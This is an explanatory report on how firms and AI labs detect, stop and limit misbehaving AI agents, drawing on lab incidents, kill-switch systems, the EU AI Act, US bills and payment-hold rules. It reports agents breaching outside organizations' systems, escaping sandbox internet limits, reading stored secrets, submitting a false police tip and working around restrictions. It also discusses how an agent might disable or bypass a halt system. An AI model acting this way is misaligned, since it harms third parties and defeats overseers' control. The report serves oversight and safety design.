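After OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) adds that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, that the earliest incidents dated from April, and that two of the three organizations hadn't noticed.

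In these cases, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in a testing partner's setup had left them connected. The models therefore didn't have to break out of anything to reach real systems, and they attacked those systems as though they were part of the exercise. Anthropic didn't detect the attacks for about three months, and it started looking only because a competitor had published its own failure.

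Anthropic admits that its monitoring had mostly not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It watched some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If the three incidents had each occurred in a separate run, a random sample of 10% of the runs would have had only about a 27% chance of including at least one of them.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later, much larger search found four incidents in total, all in tests built by the same partner. This suggests that such breaches are rare, provided that the search could recognize them. It also shows that a developer can go back and check almost everything once it knows what to look for, although deciding to look before another company's incident prompts it is harder.

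In August Anthropic introduced a classifier that works faster than OpenAI's alerts. It looks for agents that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly gain internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. No human has to approve the block first, so the response time is close to zero. A false alarm ends one test run, which a developer can usually repeat, so automatic stopping is easier to accept here than in a bank's payment system.

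### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported more unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. One action took 72 days to detect. On July 18, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, as The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* recounts.

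Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and took another nine days, until October 7, to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". The police hadn't noticed the tip either, because the site had marked it as spam and never passed it to investigators. The spam filter prevented the harm, not Anthropic's monitoring or its instructions to the model.

The problem came partly from the model's instructions. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. On a strict reading, the model did not breach its instructions, because they omitted the relevant limit. A monitor that compared the model's actions with those instructions could therefore have let the tip through.

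Anthropic's new classifier might not have caught the false tip to the police about a murder either. The task was meant to use real websites, so the model had not escaped from anywhere and its internet access was expected. To flag the tip, a monitor would have needed to detect that it was false and that somebody might act on it.

*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes one of the report's clearer cases, in which the model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped first. Most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, where Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI had used the same word for its long-running model in July. Both companies want agents that keep working when a task is difficult, and the same training seems to make some agents keep working when they meet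 a limit.

Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for the tip, but the company didn't know about it, or how little harm it had done, for 72 days. After the discovery, Anthropic ended the automated test and added a validation step for future ones, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Anthropic also said in its October report that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. As long as that block holds, an agent can't send anything to the police, even if nobody is monitoring it. OpenAI's agents also had no direct internet access, but they found a way around that restriction twice.

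## Who can stop the system after an alarm, and what do laws require?

In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions and used it to query an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. Someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

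Detection therefore took up only about a tenth of the time the agent was out of bounds. OpenAI's August rule, which gives staff 30 minutes to dismiss a top-priority alert, was already in force. Either this alert didn't count as top priority or nobody applied the rule. OpenAI then paused some work in which its most capable models use tools, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

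### What carries on after a stop

Suppose the larger retailer's refund agent has begun to accept forged receipts, and someone decides to stop it. Thirty approved refunds are waiting in the payment queue, and the agent has written a script that issues store credit every hour. The retailer can intervene at several points, but each intervention alone leaves something running.

| Action | What ends | What carries on |
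|---|---|---|
| End the model's output | The agent can't plan or request anything new | The 30 queued refunds, the hourly script and any command already running |
| Cut access to the payment tool | The agent can't request new refunds | The queue and the script, while the agent looks for another way to finish its task |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | Services refuse new requests made with them | Work under other credentials, including any the agent has copied |
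| Cancel pending actions | The queued refunds don't go out | The agent approves new ones, and refunds already paid stay paid |

It seems best to cut off the payment tool first, then cancel the queue, and then search for scripts and scheduled jobs. If staff empty the queue first, it soon starts to fill again, because at 200 decisions an hour the agent finishes a case every 18 seconds. If they stop the model's output first, queued payments may go out while they look for the person who can cancel them.

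Staff then have to find out whether each payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. An opinion piece in Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can make the problem look over while other services are still carrying out the agent's earlier instructions.

Revoking credentials works only if the firm knows which ones the agent holds. On July 19, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, and canceling the agents' original credentials would have left all of those usable. Credentials that expire automatically offer some protection. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends them so that agents don't run forever. If the refund agent's access expired after an hour, a breach could cost the retailer at most $1,600, even if nobody noticed it. But software commonly renews access automatically, so expiry limits the loss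 only if a person or an automated check can refuse the renewal.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

On November 9, 2026, OpenAI announced a system that stops a model's output across all the company's research computing. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

Control Room gives each research job, such as a training run or a test, an identification number when the job starts. The job sends this number with every request for model output to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once someone orders a stop, every engine refuses the job's requests.

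*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) attributes the delay to a cache. The engines handle so many requests that they rely on stored permissions for a short time, and a job can continue until its permission expires. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers write the code for each job and change it often, so a faulty job might not respond to a stop command. An agent can't choose its next step without its model, so withholding the model's output stops the agent even if the job's code doesn't respond.

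Control Room also fails closed. If it breaks down or someone disables it, the engines refuse every request until it works again. IT Brew raises the worry that an agent able to escape its limits could also turn off a kill switch. Under this design, an agent that disabled Control Room would stop itself along with everyone else's research. Its better option would be to find an engine that doesn't check with Control Room, and OpenAI continually scans for such engines.

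The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order. If the reviewer in September had given that order on opening the alert, the agent would have stopped about 19 minutes after it broke the rules. Control Room would have made almost no difference if the order had still taken two and a half hours. In severe cases, Control Room lets a monitor send the order itself, which is probably more valuable than its speed.

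The halt also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a job's own process may keep running after it loses access to the model, so a command the agent has already started could presumably finish. OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used Control Room or how many of the stops were mistakes. The system also covers only research. OpenAI says it can quickly withdraw the models it sells, but it doesn't say how quickly.

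OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how a model will behave. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and it tests its barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. A fast halt is useful when those barriers have failed and a monitor has detected the failure.

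In thirty-five seconds, the retailer would lose about $16 and the payment platform $28,000. Knight Capital, at the rate it lost money, would have lost about $6 million.

### Stop controls for other companies

Most firms can't build a check into the engine that runs their model, because they rent the model from someone else. They can still stop the agent at the computer it runs on or at the services it uses.

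CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, launched a product called AI Kill Switch in November 2026. It lets a security team end an agent where it is running, prevent it from restarting and cut off its access to their company's network, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. Ending the agent's process may also end commands that OpenAI's halt would leave running. But neither product can recall a payment that has reached the bank, and neither removes a password the agent has passed to another program.

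A firm can also use its cloud provider's existing controls. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a digital security company, advises firms to list all their agents, divide them into small groups and give each agent its own identity. Staff can then restrict or revoke one agent's access to one resource. The retailer could withdraw its refund agent's access to the payment tool but still let it look up orders for employees settling refunds by hand.

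Agents inside purchased software are harder to stop. If a vendor runs the refund agent on its own computers, the retailer can block the agent from its systems but may be unable to shut it down. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should shut down the agent. The contract should specify who is responsible and how to reach the vendor outside business hours.

### Who may give the order?

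A firm with a stop control has to decide who can use it. The table shows how much the retailer and the payment platform would lose between the alert and the order to stop, at the loss rates used earlier. The 30-minute figure comes from OpenAI's August rule, and the other times are guesses.

| Who orders the stop | Time until the order | Retailer's loss | Payment platform's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
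| A manager | 60 minutes | $1,600 | $2.9 million |
| Any on-call engineer | 10 minutes | $267 | $480,000 |
| Nobody, but the system stops unless someone objects in time | 30 minutes | $800 | $1.4 million |
| The monitor, automatically | None | None | None |

An on-call engineer can stop a system sooner than a 30-minute deadline would, provided the engineer answers and is willing to act. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff answered but let the test continue. At Citigroup, the staff covering for absent colleagues didn't answer. A deadline stops the system even if nobody responds, whereas a system that needs someone's order to stop keeps running. A firm can use both methods by letting any engineer stop the system immediately and setting a timer to stop it unless someone has shown the alert to be false.

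The August rule at OpenAI comes close to this, but someone still has to answer the page before anything is paused. Control Room could remove that dependence on a person if a timer sent it the pause command.

Automatic stops have no delay, but they also stop systems that are working properly. Whether to stop immediately or investigate first depends on four quantities: the chance that the alarm is real (p), the cost of a false stop (F), the rate of loss during a breach (L) and the time needed to find out (d). Waiting costs p × L × d on average, and stopping at once costs (1 − p) × F. Stopping at once is therefore cheaper when:

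p > F ÷ (F + L × d)

Suppose the retailer needs an hour to investigate, during which a real breach would cost $1,600. If it can stop the agent only by closing the whole customer service system, at a cost of $5,000, it should do so only if the alarm is at least 76% likely to be real. If the retailer can withdraw just the agent's access to the payment tool, customers wait an hour for their refunds and the cost might be $50. A 3% chance that the alarm is real would then justify a stop.

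The payment platform would lose $2.9 million in an hour, so it should stop on an alarm with a 15% chance of being real, even if each false stop costs $500,000. But 20 such alarms a day would mean 17 false stops, costing $8.5 million. The formula works for deciding whether to stop on one alarm, but a firm with this many false alarms needs a better monitor.

The formula also leaves out harm to other people. Stopping a hospital's software by mistake would do far more than $50 of harm, so a person who understands the consequences should probably decide whether to stop it. Automatic stops suit cases where the alarm is reliable and the work can wait, such as a model test or a refund above a hard limit. For a weak signal, such as a rise in the approval rate, the retailer could automatically hold new refunds while someone reviews a sample.

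People who have permission to stop a system may be too afraid to do it. An engineer may prefer to wait for a manager and share the blame for a larger loss than risk causing an obvious $500,000 loss by halting the payment platform by mistake. In May 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised settling who can stop an agent before deploying it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. A version of the guidance in New Business adds that the people responsible should be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". A firm could start by promising not to punish staff who had good reason to stop a system but turned out to be wrong.

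Someone also has to approve the restart. Technical staff know how to disconnect the agent but may not know whether the accounts are correct again, so the Gulf News article suggests agreeing beforehand who decides. OpenAI's tests show the danger of restarting too early. They resumed on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

### Is the hard part knowing which agent to stop?

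Critics think kill switches get too much attention. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another cybersecurity company, told Cybernews that the difficulty lies in knowing which agent to stop, in time, and proving afterward what it did. In the TechRadar opinion piece *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues that large organizations run thousands of connected models, agents and outside services, and that shutting all of them down to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent would.

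The failures described earlier mostly support these critics, though some of them sell tools for monitoring agents and so have a reason to say that monitoring is the hard part. Knight's engineers changed the seven working servers instead of the faulty one, and OpenAI overlooked a version of a model family that it thought it had shut down. Anthropic didn't know for about three months that its models had attacked three organizations, so nobody would have known to press a stop button.

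The September incident is an exception. OpenAI knew which run was at fault within 15 minutes but still took two and a half hours to stop it. Stopping a system can therefore take longer than identifying the fault, and if a firm spends everything on monitoring, its alarms may reach people who don't know what they are allowed to do.

Identifying each copy of an agent also makes stopping it less disruptive. If ten copies of the refund agent share one set of credentials, the retailer can't tell from the payment records which copy approved the forged receipts, and revoking the credentials stops all ten. With separate credentials, staff can stop one copy and leave the other nine working, so by the formula above they can act on weaker evidence.

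### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act puts its oversight duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit. Three of its articles cover oversight and monitoring:

- Article 14 binds the provider, usually the company that developed the system. The provider must design it so that people can understand its limits, resist automation bias, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. The system must come to a halt in a safe state.
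- Article 26 binds the deployer, the organization that uses the system. It must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system performs. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.
- Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analyzing data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use.

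None of these articles sets a numerical time limit for detecting a breach or stopping the system. Article 26 does require overseers to have "authority", so a deployer can't comply by naming someone who has no power to act. The requirement for a safe state also means that a provider can't simply add an off switch if turning the system off would hurt people.

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU has since postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Article 72 concerns the same high-risk systems, so it has little practical effect before those dates.

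Many automated decisions will remain outside these rules even after those dates. The Act's list doesn't include refunds. It includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not claims settlement, and its entry on credit scoring exempts fraud detection. Article 55, a separate part of the Act, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks, protect their systems against attack and report serious incidents, but as TechRadar's article notes, it doesn't mention a stop button.

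### The American proposals

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, according to the official House record. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident two days earlier.

The bill would apply to companies that offer a very large AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. The bill would cover OpenAI but not a shop that uses OpenAI's models. The Department of Homeland Security could update these definitions every year.

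A covered company would have to be able to stop a model's output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or switching to an earlier version. These measures act on the model and its users, so they wouldn't cancel a payment that a customer's agent had already sent.

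After a serious incident, the department could order a company to take any of these steps. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Disobeying it could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations.

The bill sets no deadline for detecting an incident or completing a stop. After an order, the company must preserve the model and its records, notify users and confirm that it has obeyed, all "as soon as practicable". The only fixed deadline for reporting an incident to the government is 15 days after the company becomes aware of it.

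The bill also defines an incident narrowly. The definition includes interference with a shutdown, concealment from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The faulty agent on the payment platform would take about 35 hours to lose that much. These events count only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a structured test, although they had left the test environment. A company could therefore argue that the bill doesn't cover that break-in, which preceded the bill. Congress could fix this by stating that the exemption ends when a model reaches somebody else's systems.

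A Senate bill announced in September would also provide for an "emergency button", according to IT Brew. In 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order asking experts for recommendations, including on emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and independent checks that the shutoffs work. As Gulf News describes it, the order starts work on safeguards but doesn't yet require any AI company to stop a system within a given time.

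### Guidance from cybersecurity agencies

The British government has rejected an amendment by Lord Clement-Jones that would have put a kill switch into law through a cybersecurity bill. The government replied that Britain can't simply turn AI off, since people could go on building and misusing models elsewhere. That is a good argument against a national switch, but it has little bearing on whether a company should be able to stop its own agent.

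The UK's NCSC urges organizations that use AI agents to limit the agents' access, monitor their activity and keep the ability to shut them down. Its guidance of August 20, 2026, summarized in MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026), is advice, not a legal duty. SC Magazine UK reports that the guidance calls for real-time monitoring of high-risk activities, a distinct identity for each agent, short-lived credentials and the ability to halt an agent immediately. The word "immediately" is the closest the guidance comes to a time limit, and it applies to halting an agent, not to detecting that it needs to be halted.

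Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* says that the agency recommends blocking network connections by default and keeping agents separate from the services that run their models, where possible. The Gulf News article explains that emergency controls may need to interrupt the link between the two as well as stop the agent's own processes. OpenAI's Control Room does something similar by blocking a job's access to the model while leaving the job running. A small firm could get much of the same benefit by sending all its agents' requests to the model through one gateway that it can close.

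In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on AI agents. The US agencies were the National Security Agency and CISA, which would administer the AI Kill Switch Act. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends managing the risks of agents within an organization's existing security arrangements, and CISA lists continuous monitoring, strong identity management and limits on agents' autonomy among the recommendations. This guidance is also not legally binding.

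### Deadlines for reporting and for detecting

Laws on AI set deadlines for reporting incidents. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread violation. The AI Kill Switch Act would also allow 15 days from awareness.

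A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of a breach doesn't limit how long the breach can go unnoticed. Anthropic took 72 days to discover its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, and another nine to report it to them. Anthropic would have met a 15-day deadline of this kind, even though the police heard from the company 81 days after the tip.

Such a rule can favor a company that monitors badly, because the time limit doesn't start until somebody notices the problem. The EU's duty to monitor should partly counter this, since a provider that never looks would break Article 72. But an annual review and a live monitor could both count as monitoring, and the article sets no deadline for either to find a problem.

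European trading's five-second rule limits the time before an alert, but no single figure would suit every AI system. Lawmakers could require each firm to set and record a deadline for stopping its system, based on how quickly the system could do harm, and to run drills to show it can meet that deadline. An inspector could check by setting off a test alarm on a holiday night and timing how long the agent takes to stop.

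## What can a firm do when no monitor is fast enough?

A payment platform that loses $800 a second during a breach would lose a large sum before its staff could stop it, even if they did everything right. When a firm can't detect and stop a breach any sooner, it can still reduce the harm by capping how much the system does, holding actions before they take effect, releasing changes to a few cases first, or making actions reversible.

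The table applies these methods to the platform's breach described earlier. The platform makes 300,000 decisions in the 50 minutes before it stops. Of these, 60,000 are wrong, and each wrong decision costs $40.

| Method | Loss in 50 minutes | The catch |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.4 million | |
| Cap of 10 decisions a second | $240,000 | Another 90 decisions a second have to wait |
| One-hour hold on every payment | None | The platform must be able to cancel held payments |
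| Faulty change released to 1% of traffic | $24,000 | Only helps if a new release caused the fault |
| Undo that costs $2 a case and works nine times in ten | $360,000 | Somebody has to find and reverse 60,000 payments |

### Caps on rate and value

A rate cap has to be high enough for the busiest legitimate day, so a platform that needs to make 100 decisions a second would not accept a cap of ten. Rate caps therefore work best against faults that make a system act more often than usual. If Knight's normal trading had fitted under a cap of 100 orders a second, a fifteenth of the rate at which its faulty router sent them, the loss might have been about $31 million instead of $460 million. The platform's faulty agent works at its normal speed, so a realistic rate cap would never affect it.

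Caps on total value have the same weakness, but a firm can tighten them by setting one for each customer. CNA's *DBS to impose 12-hour cooling period for raising daily transfer limits* reports that Singapore's main retail banks did this in 2025. If an account has at least S$50,000 and more than half the money leaves within 24 hours, the bank may hold or reject further transfers. The cap therefore depends on the customer's balance, and the customer doesn't have to choose a figure.

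A thief could still empty an account of S$100,000 in three days by taking exactly half on the first day, half the remainder on the second, and the last S$25,000 on the third, when the balance is below the rule's threshold. But the cap would slow the theft from minutes to days, which gives the customer a fair chance of noticing.

Panda (2026) reports in *RBI looks to arm customers with a 'stop switch' for digital payments* that draft rules from India's central bank would let customers cap their payments per transaction, per recipient and per day. The recipient cap is useful because a thief would need many accounts to collect a large sum. A refund agent could have a similar cap for each customer, so that one person with forged receipts couldn't use up the whole daily limit.

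### Holding an action before it takes effect

If the firm holds each action for one hour, a breach causes no losses as long as the firm detects it, stops the system and cancels the waiting actions within that hour. After that, losses build up at the usual rate. Unlike a low rate cap, a hold doesn't reduce the number of decisions, so a statistical monitor gets its evidence as quickly as before. The platform would have 360,000 payments waiting at any time, but the monitor that needs 160 decisions would still have them in 1.6 seconds.

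The Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (April 2026) proposed this kind of hold for transfers of ₹10,000 (about $108) or more. The customer's bank would provisionally debit the account but wait an hour before sending the money, and the customer could cancel for any reason during that hour. Payment Expert (2026) notes that Monzo, a British online bank, had recently introduced a similar feature.

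The ₹10,000 threshold is well chosen because transfers above it make up about 45% of reported frauds but 98.5% of the money lost. If those shares applied to the 2.8 million frauds reported in 2025, the larger ones cost about $1,900 each on average and the smaller ones $24. A firm can therefore leave most small payments alone and still cover nearly all the money at risk. The hold would have prevented only some of the losses it covered, because some victims would still believe the scammer an hour later. The Reserve Bank also warned that scammers might persuade victims to use the exemption for urgent payments.

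The UK holds fewer payments for longer. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) lets a bank delay a payment for up to four business days, but only if the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody has deceived the customer. An unusual payment isn't enough by itself. This spares most customers any delay, but it depends on the bank noticing the suspicious payment, whereas India's hold would have worked even when the bank suspected nothing.

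Since March 2026, DBS, Singapore's largest bank, has made customers wait 12 hours after adding a new recipient before they can send that recipient money. It also sends an alert to the contact details it already has for the customer. The small shop could do the same when somebody changes a customer's bank details. If no refund could go to the new account for 12 hours, the real customer would have time to object, and customers who hadn't changed their details would get refunds as quickly as before.

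A firm also has to decide what happens if nobody responds during the hold. Under India's April proposal, the payment would have gone through. The November draft drops the mandatory hold and lets customers name a trusted person to approve transfers above an amount they choose. If that person doesn't approve within an hour, the bank cancels the transfer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). Canceling by default is safer when the likely failure is that nobody reviews the payment, but it also blocks legitimate payments when the trusted person is asleep. The scheme is voluntary and excludes transfers through UPI, India's instant payment network.

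### Releasing a change to a few cases first

On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed by then. If the company had sent the update to 1% of its customers' computers first and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for updates of this kind.

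*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a framework for using AI in software security, would let an AI system install its own software fixes without approval under three conditions. Each fix must have passed a fixed set of tests, go first to a small group (called a canary), and roll back automatically if something goes wrong. Without automatic rollback, a person would have to approve each fix.

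How much a canary helps depends on how the firm detects the fault. Suppose a phone company's software decides ten bill-credit requests a second and gets 2% of them wrong. A new rule raises the error rate to 6%, and each wrong credit costs $25. The table shows the extra losses.

| Stage | New rule applies to everyone | New rule applies to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| A routine report reveals the fault after 30 minutes | $18,000 | $180 |
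| Or a statistical monitor reveals it after 250 decisions | $250, in 25 seconds | $250, in 42 minutes |
| Staff take 10 minutes to withdraw the rule | $6,000 | $60 |

If the report always takes 30 minutes, the canary cuts the loss during detection a hundredfold. But CUSUM, the statistical method described earlier, needs about 250 decisions to detect this change if it is set to raise one false alarm per 100,000 decisions. Those decisions include the same ten extra errors whether they arrive in seconds or over most of an hour. The canary still reduces the loss during the ten-minute response, so the total falls from $6,250 to $310, about a twentieth as much. Because the whole saving comes from that response time, the canary would save nothing if the monitor withdrew the rule automatically.

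At 1% of traffic, the monitor would raise a false alarm about every 12 days, compared with every three hours at full traffic, so the company can recover a little of the lost speed by making the monitor more sensitive during the trial. Allowing ten times as many false alarms would cut the delay from 42 minutes to about 27.

Small faults take a long trial to detect. If the new rule raised the error rate only to 2.5%, the monitor would need about 5,300 decisions to detect the change, which would take nine minutes at full traffic and about 15 hours at 1% of traffic. A company that extends the rule to everyone after one hour without an alarm has ruled out only severe faults.

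Knight's failure shows another limit of this method. When the market opened, the faulty setup was, by accident, on only one of the firm's eight servers, but that server had no limit on the number of orders it could send. Releasing a change to 1% of cases limits the harm to about 1% only if those cases can't generate unlimited further actions, so a canary release also needs a cap on the number of actions.

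### Making actions reversible

If each attempt to undo a wrong payment cost the platform $2 and nine in ten attempts succeeded, the average harm per wrong decision would fall from $40 to $6. The platform would then have 83 seconds instead of 12.5 before its losses reached $10,000, and the larger retailer would have almost 42 hours.

Firms can make deletions reversible by keeping backups or by deleting in stages. AWS, for example, waits 7 to 30 days before destroying a customer's encryption key, after which the customer can never read the data that key protected. The key stops working as soon as the wait begins, so any program that still needs it fails while the customer can still cancel the deletion. This seems better than a simple delay, because people find out what the deletion will do before it becomes permanent.

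A firm can use backups to recover data after every other control has failed. Ghanem describes a 2025 trial in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database, although its instructions prohibited any changes. The company restored the data from a snapshot. Its software vendor then separated test data from live data, improved the rollback feature and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

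*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or person undoing the action must already have permission to restore that state, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. A bank transfer to a stranger usually fails the last two. A refund as store credit can meet all three until the customer looks at their balance. After that, canceling the credit may still be easy, but the customer will notice.

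Before a firm lets an agent act, it can check whether the action can be undone. *POLAR* (2026) works out the recovery steps for a proposed action so that a person can inspect them before approving it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives each task a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1, which depends on the agent's tools and is known before the task starts. The ratio could help a firm compare tasks, but a task with a high ratio can still be risky if its one irreversible step is the payment.

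### The action envelope

Ghanem combines several of these ideas in an "action envelope". An accountable person approves a class of actions in advance and sets the bounds within which the system may take them at full speed. Every action in the envelope should be reversible within a time the firm can tolerate, and staff audit a sample afterwards. Any other action waits for approval, and if it can't wait, the system may not take it.

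For the small shop, the envelope might include store credits of up to $200 and card refunds that the shop holds for an hour. A refund to newly changed bank details would wait for a supervisor's approval. Only the accountable person could widen the envelope, and the shop would record who did so and when.

People can decide on the response in advance, while they have time to think, as stock exchanges do with preset trading halts. This approach suits cyber defense, where software may have to disconnect a computer that is leaking data before anyone can respond to an alert. Ghanem would let the software do this without approval if the firm has tested that it can reconnect the computer automatically.

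However, the rule for assigning actions is looser than the definition, because it also admits urgent actions that nobody can undo if an independent check can verify them. The envelope then depends on the quality of the check, so a firm that wants to rely on reversibility should leave this exception out. Ghanem reports no experiment with the framework, and each firm has to set its own thresholds.

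### How an envelope can fail

The accountable person may be wrong about what the firm can undo. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that AI agents use on a scale from fully restorable to irreversible. One of the two then reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI model's help, agreed with only 75, and judged 67 tools harder to undo than first rated. This doesn't show which ratings were right, but it does show that careful people can easily disagree about what can be undone.

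Whether an action is reversible can also depend on details that nobody would think to mention. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. In a text editor with formatting, all three browsers lost the draft. An envelope that listed "close a tab" as reversible would therefore be wrong for some staff.

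Rollback also needs a safe state to return to. In all eight tests where somebody had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the earlier copy erased that person's work. If the shop restored yesterday's order database to remove a batch of wrong refunds, it would lose today's orders and still not get the money back. CrowdStrike withdrew its update in 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't start properly to receive the correction, so people had to repair them one at a time.

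When an agent runs continuously, a false record in its memory can affect many later decisions. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that rollback was the rarest capability in such systems. Most couldn't identify which decisions had relied on a bad record, so they couldn't return to a state known to be good. Rolling back effects outside the system, such as payments, was rarer still.

Small permitted actions can add up to a large loss. *Regulating AI Agents* recounts how Anthropic let Claude run an office vending machine for about a month. The model sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked, and the business lost money. At the Wall Street Journal's office, a later version lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A limit on single actions would probably have allowed most of the discounts.

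A large number of actions can also make reversal impossible in practice. If undoing one payment took a person three minutes, undoing the platform's 60,000 wrong payments would take 3,000 hours, or a week's work for 75 people. The envelope therefore needs a cap on the running total of actions, based on how many the firm could reverse.

Other people may act before the firm does. In Estonia, people lost nearly €30 million to scammers in a year, and only a few percent of victims got their money back, according to ERR News' *Estonia allows banks to suspend suspicious payments to combat internet fraud*. Even holding a payment can mislead others. Payment firms told the Financial Conduct Authority that a shop might assume a delayed payment had failed and keep the goods, then receive the money days later.

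### What does slowing down cost?

Holds and tight caps slow correct decisions as well as wrong ones, and speed is part of what makes automation valuable. Suppose an hour's wait costs one cent per decision in lost goodwill. The hold would cost the payment platform about $31.5 million a year and save $2.4 million in each 50-minute breach, so it would be worthwhile only if the platform had more than 13 such breaches a year. The threshold is the same for the retailer, because the cost and the benefit both rise in proportion to throughput.

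Holding payments selectively is much easier to justify. If the platform could cover nearly all the money at risk by holding only 5% of payments, as India's threshold was meant to do, one breach every 18 months would justify the cost. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, likewise suggest full autonomy for low-risk routine work, supervision for moderate risks and human decisions for high ones. They count basic customer support as low risk, which is reasonable for answering questions about an order but not for sending money to a new bank account.

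Requiring approval for every action that can't easily be reversed would also interrupt a lot of ordinary work. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a policy to recorded test runs by an AI agent. Of 770 harmless runs in which the agent had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without stopping for approval.

A firm that imposes a delay may not bear the cost. In New Zealand, a bank held a customer's $500,000 transfer to buy gold because it suspected a scam. The customer said the exchange rate moved during the delay and the gold cost more. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme rejected the complaint about the delay, though the customer accepted $1,500 for how the bank had communicated (*Fraud check delays well worth the inconvenience, says Banking Ombudsman*, 2026). In the UK, a bank that delays a payment owes the customer any resulting interest and charges, but not wider losses such as a missed investment.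 Banks may therefore delay more payments than their customers would want.

Delay does the most damage when the automated action is a safeguard. If a bank's software had to wait an hour before freezing a stolen card, the thief would have an hour to use it. A firm that waits for approval before disconnecting a hacked computer gives the attacker more time to copy data. The neurologist Jeffrey Saver estimated in 2006 that a typical large stroke destroys 1.9 million brain cells a minute. Software that spots a likely stroke on a scan should therefore alert a specialist immediately, since a false alert takes only a few minutes of the specialist's time. A doctor should still decide on treatment, because it is much harder to undo.

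### When to slow, block or monitor

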